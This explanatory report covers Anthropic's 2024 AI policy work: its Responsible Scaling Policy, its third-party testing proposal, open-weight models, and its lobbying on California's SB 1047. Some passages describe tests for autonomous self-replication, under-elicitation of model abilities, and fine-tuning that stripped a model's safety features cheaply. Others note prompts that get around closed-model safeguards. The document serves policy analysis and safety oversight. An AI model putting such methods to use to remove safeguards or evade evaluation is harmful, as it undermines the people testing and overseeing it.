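# Anthropic's AI policy writing in 2024, from third-party testing to targeted regulation

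## What did Anthropic publish on AI policy in 2024, and what had its own safety rules taught it?

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. By 2024 it was one of a few developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which take very large amounts of computing power to train. That year it published a series of posts and letters on how governments should test and regulate such models. Much of the advice drew on the company's internal rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The RSP requires Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

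In 2024, the United States had no federal statute on frontier AI. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 had directed government agencies to work on the subject. One of them, the Commerce Department's NTIA, consulted the public on models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The UK and US each had a new AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's.

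### The texts and their authors

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, ran its policy work in 2024. He had reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg before joining OpenAI in 2016 (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). He testified to a House committee in 2025 as co-founder and head of policy. The Verge reported that he left that post in March 2026, after more than five years, and became head of public benefit. In that role he leads the Anthropic Institute, an in-house group that studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Anthropic announced at the same time that Sarah Heck now runs public policy.

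None of the 2024 blog posts carries a byline, so it would be guesswork to credit any of them to Clark personally. The two letters on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, do have signatures. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's lead for state and local policy, signed the July letter, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the August one. The main texts of the year were:

- March 25: *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a proposal for outside testing of frontier models
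- May 20: *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an account of the first eight months under the RSP
- June 26: *Expanding access to Claude for government*, on special terms of use for government customers
- July 23: a letter to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it
- August 21: a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on the amended bill
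- October 15: a revised RSP
- October 31: *The case for targeted regulation*, a set of principles for legislation

Anthropic also wrote about its precautions for that year's elections.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Version 1.0 of the policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as ones that kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Other company policies covered misinformation, bias and similar harms.

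The core of the RSP is a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Some precautions protect the model's weights (its trained parameters), which a thief could copy and run. Others limit what users can do with the model.

| Level | What the model can do | Main precautions |
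|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe. Examples are a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2, which covered Anthropic's models in 2023 and 2024 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapons information that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful | Protect the weights from opportunistic attackers, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test for signs of ASL-3 |
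| ASL-3, in preparation | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level ability to act autonomously | Make theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, release the model only if expert attackers fail to get dangerous help from it |
| ASL-4 | Left open, with a promise to define it before training any ASL-3 model | Left open |

The procedure starts from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that a model must not have under the current precautions. Version 1.0 set the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and gather resources without human help.

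Anthropic then has to test for the capability. It promised to do so every time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, including during training. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of a model that has already finished its main training.

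A model could become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, the next test would be due at four times its effective compute, while the real danger should begin no earlier than about six times. Anthropic would then catch the model before it became dangerous, provided the company had estimated the buffer correctly.

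If a model sets off the alarm and the security measures for the next level are in place, training continues under those measures. Otherwise, training stops while staff work out how dangerous the model is. If they find that the test was too cautious, they write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until the company has defined that level and built its security measures. If a model has already passed the threshold for the next level, the company locks down the weights, and senior executives consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

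The plan left much to Anthropic's discretion, since the company would decide whether an alarm had been false. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. Outside reviewers at IAPS wanted tighter terms. Their paper *Responsible Scaling*, which compared company policies with government guidance, judged the risk thresholds probably too high and recommended that a government or industry body set standard ones. It also objected that the RSP lumped biological and cyber threats together as "misuse" and, outside the emergency clause, had no provision for telling governments about a dangerous model.

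### The first eight months

The post of May 20, 2024 came out just before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic used it to restate the RSP as five commitments:

1. Identify and publish "Red Line Capabilities", abilities too dangerous to store or deploy under ASL-2 precautions.
2. Test for them, and act as if a model has them when tests cannot show otherwise.
3. Build an ASL-3 standard strong enough for such models, and pause training or deployment until it can be applied.
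4. Before doing anything that needs ASL-3, publish the next set of red lines, beyond which ASL-3 would no longer suffice.
5. Set up checks on the company itself, including stress tests of its evaluations, outside or public validation of its safeguards, and oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

The more informative part of the post is about testing. Anthropic was checking its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and had found no method that worked well for all of them. Question-and-answer tests are quick to build and run, but they are a poor substitute for the long and messy work of causing real harm. Human trials come closer to that work. Researchers give one group the model and another a search engine, then compare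 how far each gets with a task. These trials take a long time, and Anthropic had learned that they give meaningful results only with good expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics.

The most informative tests of autonomy were automated tasks, in which the model acts by itself in a simulated computing environment. Realistic environments are hard to engineer and must also be secured. Staff had to review the model's tool use by hand when a task involved the open internet, and isolate any vulnerable machines. Expert red-teaming, where specialists probe the model freely and read its transcripts, is less rigorous and harder to reproduce, but it can reveal things that a fixed test would miss.

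With all four methods, a tester who gets no dangerous answer can't be sure whether the model is harmless or they didn't try hard enough. Better prompts, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning in a particular field can bring out hidden abilities, so Anthropic concluded that no one can guarantee that a test has revealed everything a model can do. The remedy is for testers to try hard to make the model succeed at the dangerous task, as a thief with stolen weights would. But Anthropic acknowledged in the post that there is no clear boundary between drawing out an ability through extreme effort and training the model to have it.

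Anthropic had roughly estimated this gap in its report on Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model at the time. Staff guessed that with three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, and no more pretraining, the model had about a 30% chance of reaching the warning level for autonomous replication, the same chance of reaching at least one of the CBRN warning levels, and a 5% chance of reaching the cyber warning level.

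The RSP had also begun to change how the company worked. About 8% of employees were in security-related jobs. Anthropic considered a compromised employee device the most likely way for model weights to be stolen, so it was introducing temporary access rights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Staff could now report breaches of the RSP anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 1.0 had required such a channel only by the time the company reached ASL-3.

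### Ambiguity and over-specific rules

The two admissions in the May post that matter most for what Anthropic later told legislators are that its original RSP was ambiguous in places and that, where research questions are still open, very specific requirements are "unlikely to stand the test of time". In the July letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) turned this into an argument against detailed state rules. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the RSP, and applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models was unlikely to be better at foreseeing how its rules would work. In its August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) recommended requiring companies to have a safety process without dictating its contents, and suggested that prescriptive rules might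 make sense in two or three years. In its October post on targeted regulation, Anthropic described RSPs as a prototype for regulation.

The argument draws on first-hand but narrow experience, that of one company interpreting its own rules over two major product launches by the time of the July letter. That experience also supports more than one conclusion. An ambiguous rule can be made clearer instead of looser, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to read an ambiguous rule in its own favour. Anthropic recognised this danger, explaining in May that it fixed in advance which test results would count as intolerable so that pressure to ship products would not erode the standard, even though this made for "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". In March, it had called testing under RSPs insufficient because such testing relied on the decisions of single private companies.

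Readers of the May post raised similar points in an online discussion, and an Anthropic employee answered several of them. One reader asked what it meant for safeguards to be "validated", and whether the company was already doing it. The employee pointed to the safety evaluations that Anthropic reported to the US government, and granted that it is very hard to validate that any protection against serious attackers is sufficient. The same reader wanted to see the policy on reporting breaches, since a company with a weak system could publish a similar announcement. The employee replied that outsiders can learn little from a published document about whether managers uphold it, and that releasing internal papers takes time and can lead to misreading. The reader largely accepted this and proposed, as a compromise, that an outside auditor read such policies and publish a verdict.

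In a sharper exchange about the 30% estimates, a reader asked how likely a model had to be to reach a warning level within three months before the company should treat it as having done so. The employee answered that the warning levels were already well below the real danger, and that tying a pause to a forecast would distort the forecasts. He added that his own estimates were about the next round of tests, which staff had not yet written, so nobody should treat the figures as very precise.

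The October 15 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It added a threshold for automating AI research and changed autonomous replication from a trigger for ASL-3 to a checkpoint that prompts further study. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic promised to notify the US government of any model that needed more than ASL-2 and to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

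Part of the reason was a review of the first year. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking. A finding more directly related to safety was that in some evaluations, testers had skipped standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, that might have raised its scores slightly.

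Some readers saw the revision as a retreat. One argued that whether a model was deemed dangerous now depended on the judgment of executives with every incentive to release it. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that under the new one the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve or reject a case that staff have already made. The critic conceded both points but maintained that a 50% pass mark had been a more objective trigger than an internal report.

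## How did Anthropic want AI systems tested, and what rules did it set itself for elections and government users?

In March 2024, seven months before it revised the RSP, Anthropic proposed that outsiders help judge whether a model was safe, because it thought testing by each company under its own RSP was not enough. It wanted tests that people broadly trusted and that applied to every developer of frontier models, much as safety standards apply to all makers of food, medicine, cars and aircraft.

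Most existing rules deal with one industry or one use. Anthropic called models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini "everything machines", because businesses can adapt them to a vast number of purposes and each product inherits some of the underlying model's abilities and flaws. A regulator that checks only medical software would see a small part of what the model can do. Anthropic also wanted to act early because it expected a serious accident to provoke rushed rules that would be both stifling and ineffective.

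### A fast screen, then an expert test

Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a quick automated screen for many possible dangers, set to avoid passing dangerous models. If the screen found a potential problem, a more thorough test would follow, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability.

Among other dangers, Anthropic wanted to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose an automated set of questions screens 50 models, two of which could provide such help. If the screen flags models only on strong evidence, it might flag three and miss one of the two dangerous ones, which would then go on sale. If it flags models on weaker evidence, it might flag twelve, including both dangerous ones. Biologists would then waste time on ten harmless models, but they would have only twelve to examine instead of 50.

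In the second stage, the biologists would work with each flagged model and try to get real help from it. If they succeeded, Anthropic suggested removing the ability from the widely available version of the model, or offering it only to customers whose identity the company had checked. It would also make sure the relevant government agencies knew. Anthropic presented these as steps it would take itself, and did not specify what a regulator could do about a company that released the model anyway.

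The screen is the weak point because companies would run it on their own models. If a company tests carelessly, a dangerous model can look harmless and never reach the experts. Anthropic's review of the first year found that its own testers had skipped some standard techniques. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the October 2024 revision, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation", or failure to draw out the models' abilities. He or she added that the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have put them over. More capable models would not have that margin. In March, Anthropic had partly addressed this problem by asking for third parties who could audit a company's testing procedures as well as run tests themselves.

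### Who would test, and when the law should require it

Anthropic expected many kinds of organisation to test AI systems. Companies could hire specialist firms, as Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The law could also require companies to use such firms, much like financial audits. University researchers could run their own testing programmes, some under government supervision. Government agencies would carry out a small number of compulsory tests, chiefly on national security, where some of the necessary knowledge is classified. To make this testing possible, Anthropic wanted more money for NIST, the US standards agency, and a national research cloud on which academics could study frontier models.

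Anthropic expected the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before a company could deploy a model widely. It wanted companies to do practice runs first, to find out whether the tests worked and whether outsiders could confirm the results. It thought the rules should cover only the models that needed the most computing power, and that lawmakers should make a test compulsory only where companies had poor incentives to regulate themselves and the gain in safety outweighed the burden.

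Anthropic called this the "minimal viable policy". It reasoned that every rule takes time and money from regulators and companies, and is hard to remove once it is law. It also wanted tests to be accurate and easy to run, because inaccurate tests would achieve nothing and tests that were hard to run would favour rich companies. These are good reasons to choose tests carefully, but they don't settle when testing should become mandatory. Anthropic wanted work to start at once because the system would take a long time to build, yet it set no date or condition for moving from practice runs to legal requirements.

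Anthropic had been more definite nine months earlier, in June 2023, when it asked for mandatory red-teaming by outsiders in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*. The comment answered an NTIA consultation on AI accountability, separate from the agency's 2024 consultation on open-weight models. Anthropic said the government would first have to establish good testing options, since almost all the people with the right skills worked at AI companies.

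| Subject | June 2023 comment | March 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| External testing | A condition of releasing advanced models, once good options exist | Likely to become a legal requirement in some form, after practice runs |
| Large training runs | Confidential registration with the government before training, for runs of about 10^26 operations or more | No proposal |
| A model that proves too dangerous | Halt deployment and notify regulators | The company restricts the ability and makes sure that agencies know |
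| Testers' access | The ability to fine-tune the model | No proposal |

Registration may have disappeared because President Biden's executive order already required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The silence about access is harder to explain, because Anthropic had warned in 2023 that testers with only an ordinary customer's access could not properly assess a highly capable model. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised data, often enables a model to do new tasks, and a criminal could fine-tune a model too. Giving outside testers the model's weights would risk theft, so Anthropic was building an interface that would let them fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. If a law required third-party tests but did not guarantee such access, the tests might make dangerous models look safe.

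### Independent testers and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Anthropic acknowledged that a rich AI company could do this, and that some of its own ideas about open models were prone to it. It proposed building up testing capacity outside the large companies, so that governments and universities would not depend on them. It was warier of industry-run consortia, which might favour approaches with high compliance costs that big firms can more easily afford.

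Third-party testing works only if the testers are independent, and Anthropic's experience gave some reason to doubt that they would be. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether its models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Anthropic reported in 2023 that auditors still relied heavily on people at the AI companies, who knew best how to get results from the models. It recognised the conflict of interest and suggested that companies and auditors temporarily exchange staff. Exchanges would spread expertise but also bring testers closer to the companies they were judging. Accounting has a similar problem because companies usually pay their own auditors. Public funding, which Anthropic also wanted, would do more to keep testers independent.

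In June 2024, Anthropic reported that it had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. The institute tested the model and shared its results with its US counterpart. This was close to what the March post had described, including the cooperation between countries. But Anthropic had volunteered for the test, and in its announcement it did not give the results or say whether they had affected the release.

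Four months later, in the discussion of the revised RSP, one reader suggested that a more ambitious policy would include strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no organisation able to perform such an audit and that it "feels to me like a fabricated option". The employee added that Anthropic had promised to seek comments from outside experts and to fund new evaluators.

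Another reader objected that METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, was keen to try auditing but had lacked the access to do it properly. The reader suggested that Anthropic could share models before release, give METR better access and let it publish its findings. A METR commenter conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice, but thought companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint. The commenter added that METR could also do less demanding work, such as reviewing a testing plan or placing an employee inside a company to observe. The commenter wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but that nobody could provide it.

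METR had its own interest in gaining access, but its account fits Anthropic's earlier warning about testers with too little access. Both sides agreed that skilled auditors were also scarce. Of the two shortages, Anthropic could have fixed only the lack of access by itself. The 2026 version of its policy still gave outside review a limited role. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, an independent third party must review a risk report if the model meets a very high bar for capability and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

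### Open-weight models

Anthropic published the March post two days before comments closed on NTIA's 2024 consultation, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Anthropic considered the vast majority of existing AI systems, and perhaps all of them, safe to release openly. It credited open research with much of the field's progress and recognised that openness helps people find security flaws. It was concerned about future frontier models if they turned out to make catastrophes possible, but it considered it unresolved whether they would.

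The concern is that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer restrict how the model is used if it discovers a dangerous use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, or allow only vetted customers to fine-tune the model. Without that control, a developer would need to train the model before release to resist misuse, and make that training survive fine-tuning by strangers. Anthropic admitted that this would be very costly.

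NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed the consultation, cited research in which fine-tuning removed the safety features of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. It also noted that users can get around some safeguards on closed models with clever prompts or by fine-tuning through the company's own interface. The difference is therefore one of degree, though NTIA found significantly fewer safeguards on open models.

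Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones could remove some of its competitors. "Anthropic is not an impartial actor here," the company wrote, and it said it lacked the legitimacy to decide what others should release. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and to apply the same tests to open and closed models. The design of those tests could still favour closed models. If the testers require a model's safeguards to survive fine-tuning by anyone, passing will be much harder for an open model.

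The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes selected comments to the agency. In it, the venture capital firm a16z advises caution about calls to treat open models differently, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, considered restrictions costly and of little benefit. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton urged NTIA to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what closed ones already pose. OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, gave NTIA an example of an advantage of closed models. It had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running downloaded copies on their own machines.

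NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, encourage or if appropriate compel audits of both open and closed models, and prepare to act. This was fairly close to Anthropic's position, since both wanted measurement before restrictions. But NTIA conceded that evidence of danger might emerge only after a model's release, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. Compulsory tests before release would help if they were good enough to find the danger.

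Anthropic returned to open-weight models in the questions and answers attached to its October 2024 post on targeted regulation. It wanted rules based on measured risk that neither favoured nor disfavoured these models as such. If open-weight models carried special risks, for instance because anyone could fine-tune them, Anthropic thought regulation should encourage their developers to address those risks.

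By July 2026, press reports said some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied, in a statement Anthropic published, that the company had never advocated one. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he said the most dangerous model might be one that a state trained in secret and never released. He argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop terrorists or criminal hackers either. He preferred tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale by training on its outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

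Amodei also disagreed with parts of an open letter from many technology companies defending open weights. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while defences would take years.

His denial is consistent with the March and October 2024 posts, in which Anthropic proposed no general ban on open weights. But compulsory testing could still prevent the release of a particular open model that failed, which for its developer would be much the same as a ban. Amodei himself thought that open models potentially carried more risk because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them.

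### Elections

Anthropic applied a smaller version of its testing approach to the 2024 elections. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, published that February, it said its usage policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns. American users who asked for voting information would see an offer to go to TurboVote, a service run by a nonpartisan organisation.

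For election risks, Anthropic reversed the order of testing it had proposed for frontier models, starting with experts and then using automated tests. In what it called policy vulnerability testing, subject experts probed the model in depth for false, biased or harmful answers. Staff then used the findings to build automated evaluations, which could cover many more questions and measure whether a fix had worked. In *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (June 2024), Anthropic reported that new standing instructions had made Claude more likely to mention its knowledge cutoff date, and that further training had made it more likely to refer people to authoritative sources. These results came from Anthropic's own tests, which measured changes in Claude's answers, not whether voters were better informed.

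In its December review, *Elections and AI in 2024*, Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The low share is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but a few skilled propagandists could do harm without noticeably raising it.

### Government users

Anthropic's rules were more flexible for governments. In June 2024 it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available through Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies and its separate cloud for government customers. Anthropic also wrote contractual exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early. Anthropic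 argued that such warnings could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at ASL-2, so they would not automatically extend to a more dangerous model. Anthropic promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly. The arrangement still depended on government customers, which had far more power than the company, accepting limits on what they could do.

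The Pentagon later refused to accept Anthropic's restrictions on government use. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

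## What did Anthropic want changed in SB 1047, and what did it get?

Anthropic's March 2024 post on testing left open when the law should force an AI company to act. The company needed a more definite answer to respond to SB 1047, a bill in California, its home state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. The state Senate passed it 32–1, and by July the Assembly was considering it.

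### The bill in July 2024

The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) applied to "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also qualified.

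The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, or mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan much like Anthropic's RSP. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm. The bill's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. The SSP also had to specify tests, and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

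Developers also had to be able to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. A developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' certifications and write guidance that developers had to consider. From 2027 it could change the computing-power threshold, but not the $100 million one. The Attorney General could sue over any violation. From 2026, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, even if the model had harmed nobody. A court could order a company to shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

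In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these requirements "not onerous". It pointed out that companies would not need a licence, and that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Anthropic objected to the state deciding whether a company's precautions were good enough. It did not object to the burden of complying, since it had found its own RSP a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training.

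### Anthropic's alternative

In its July 23 letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill as written but offered to support it if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", the idea that frontier developers should have a plan like an SSP, be honest with the public about how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic did not believe private companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own.

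Anthropic objected most to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state takes a developer to court for inadequate precautions before anything has gone wrong. It thought this could suit a mature industry with known best practices, but AI safety researchers were still working out what those practices were, as Anthropic knew from its own RSP. If the state guessed wrong, Anthropic argued, companies would put their effort into rules that did little for safety and might be stuck with them for years. Anthropic also thought it impractical to specify every test before a training run that might last several months.

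In place of pre-harm enforcement, it proposed a deterrence model with three parts:

1. A company that spends more than $100 million on training a model must publish an SSP, but the state does not dictate its contents.
2. Before a catastrophe, the state mainly enforces honesty. It can act if a company has no SSP, fails to carry it out or makes materially false statements about it, or if there is an imminent risk of catastrophe.
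3. After a catastrophe, a company shares liability if its SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster. This applies even if someone else misused the model.

The third part differs from how courts treat most general-purpose tools. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is rightly not liable when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

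With the state no longer judging SSPs in advance, Anthropic saw no need for the Frontier Model Division. It worried that officials with a vague mandate could harm startups as well as large developers. It also wanted to remove a requirement that cloud providers check the identity and plans of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, because it thought federal rules already addressed this. It asked for narrower whistleblower protections and for 15 days to report a safety incident, since a 72-hour deadline might distract the people handling the incident.

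### One company under three versions

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. Under its two-page SSP, staff will ask the model some questions about weapons and hacking, and release it if the answers look harmless. The company publishes this plan, follows it and describes it truthfully. A year later, criminals use precise instructions from the model to attack an electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage.

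| Version | Before any harm | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| July bill | The Attorney General could seek up to $20 million for the inadequate SSP, and up to $60 million for a repeat violation | The same penalties, plus damages. A court could order the company to shut down or delete the model |
| Anthropic's proposal | No case, unless the state could show an imminent risk of catastrophe | The thin SSP would count against the company, which could share liability for the $600 million |
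| Bill as passed | No penalty without an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could ask a court to order better precautions. A yearly audit would report the weaknesses | Up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages. The thin SSP would count against the company |

After the attack, the three versions look fairly similar, because damages could far exceed the penalty in each. They differ most in the year before the attack. Under the July bill, the state could punish the company for a bad plan while there was still time to improve it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would be within the law, and only the prospect of a lawsuit would push it to improve the plan.

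Suppose that, before the attack, a startup spends $15 million fine-tuning the same model, using more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the July bill, the startup would become a developer with all the duties described above. Anthropic wanted a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $200 million model, that is $20 million, so the startup would be exempt. The final bill kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and added a flat $10 million minimum, so it would still cover the startup.

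### What the amendments changed

The Assembly's appropriations committee passed an amended bill on August 15. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024), lawmakers had accepted changes proposed by Anthropic and others, partly to meet the needs of open-source developers. One change, described in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on a website campaigning for the bill, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases.

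Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that Wiener acknowledged the amendments did not give Anthropic everything it had asked for. The text the California Legislature passed at the end of August confirms this.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Consider the quality of the SSP when judging whether a company took reasonable care | Met. Quality is "relevant but not conclusive" |
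| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Met |
| Remove a rule requiring uniform public prices for models and computing power | Met |
| Have companies publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with a new agency | Met, with a copy for the Attorney General |
| Limit action before harm to missing or unimplemented SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met. Penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions do not |
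| Leave the contents of the SSP to the company | Partly met. The standard is softer, but the bill still lists nine required elements |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met. The division is gone, but the Government Operations Agency gains power to issue guidance and binding rules for audits |
| Raise the threshold for fine-tuned models | Partly met, with the $10 million minimum but not the 10% rule |
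| Relax the demand for tests that outsiders can repeat | Partly met. Companies must record those details when they test, not before training |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met. The bill no longer mentions deletion, or secure storage either |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Not met |
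| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met. The deadline is still 72 hours |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | Not met, though federal contracts take priority where they conflict with the bill |

Anthropic got most of what it wanted on penalties but much less on the related oversight rules. The first audits were even set two years earlier, in 2026 instead of 2028.

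The two versions also differ on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The July text allowed them only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and the final text dropped that condition. The Attorney General could no longer fine a company for weak precautions alone, but had a clearer route to a court order requiring better ones. In the example, an order to write a proper SSP might protect the public more than a $20 million fine, which the company could treat as a cost of doing business.

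The final bill was also stricter than Anthropic's proposal because it set a lower threshold of harm. Anthropic wanted the quality of an SSP to matter after a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Under the final bill, the state could seek a penalty if a violation caused any death, injury or damage to property.

### The letter to the governor

In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, a week before the Assembly's vote, Anthropic said the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

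The first benefit Anthropic listed was that companies would have to be more honest about safety. Some AI companies had no safety plan, others had been vague about theirs, and Anthropic thought nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic also expected liability to encourage companies to invest in research on reducing risk. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time, so it was willing to accept a state law on what was arguably a matter of national security.

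One of Anthropic's remaining worries was that audits might indirectly bring back pre-harm enforcement. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on safety and security protocols would not bind developers, but its rules for auditors would be binding. Auditors would have to judge whether a company had complied with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. If they used the agency's guidance to decide what was reasonable, companies might feel compelled to follow it. Anthropic did not expect this to happen, and companies would not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but it was concerned that the bill's wording was ambiguous.

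Anthropic's other main worry was that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before any harm had occurred, a power it called "a vector for overreach". It expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. It was willing to reconsider prescriptive rules in two to three years.

### Too weak or too strict?

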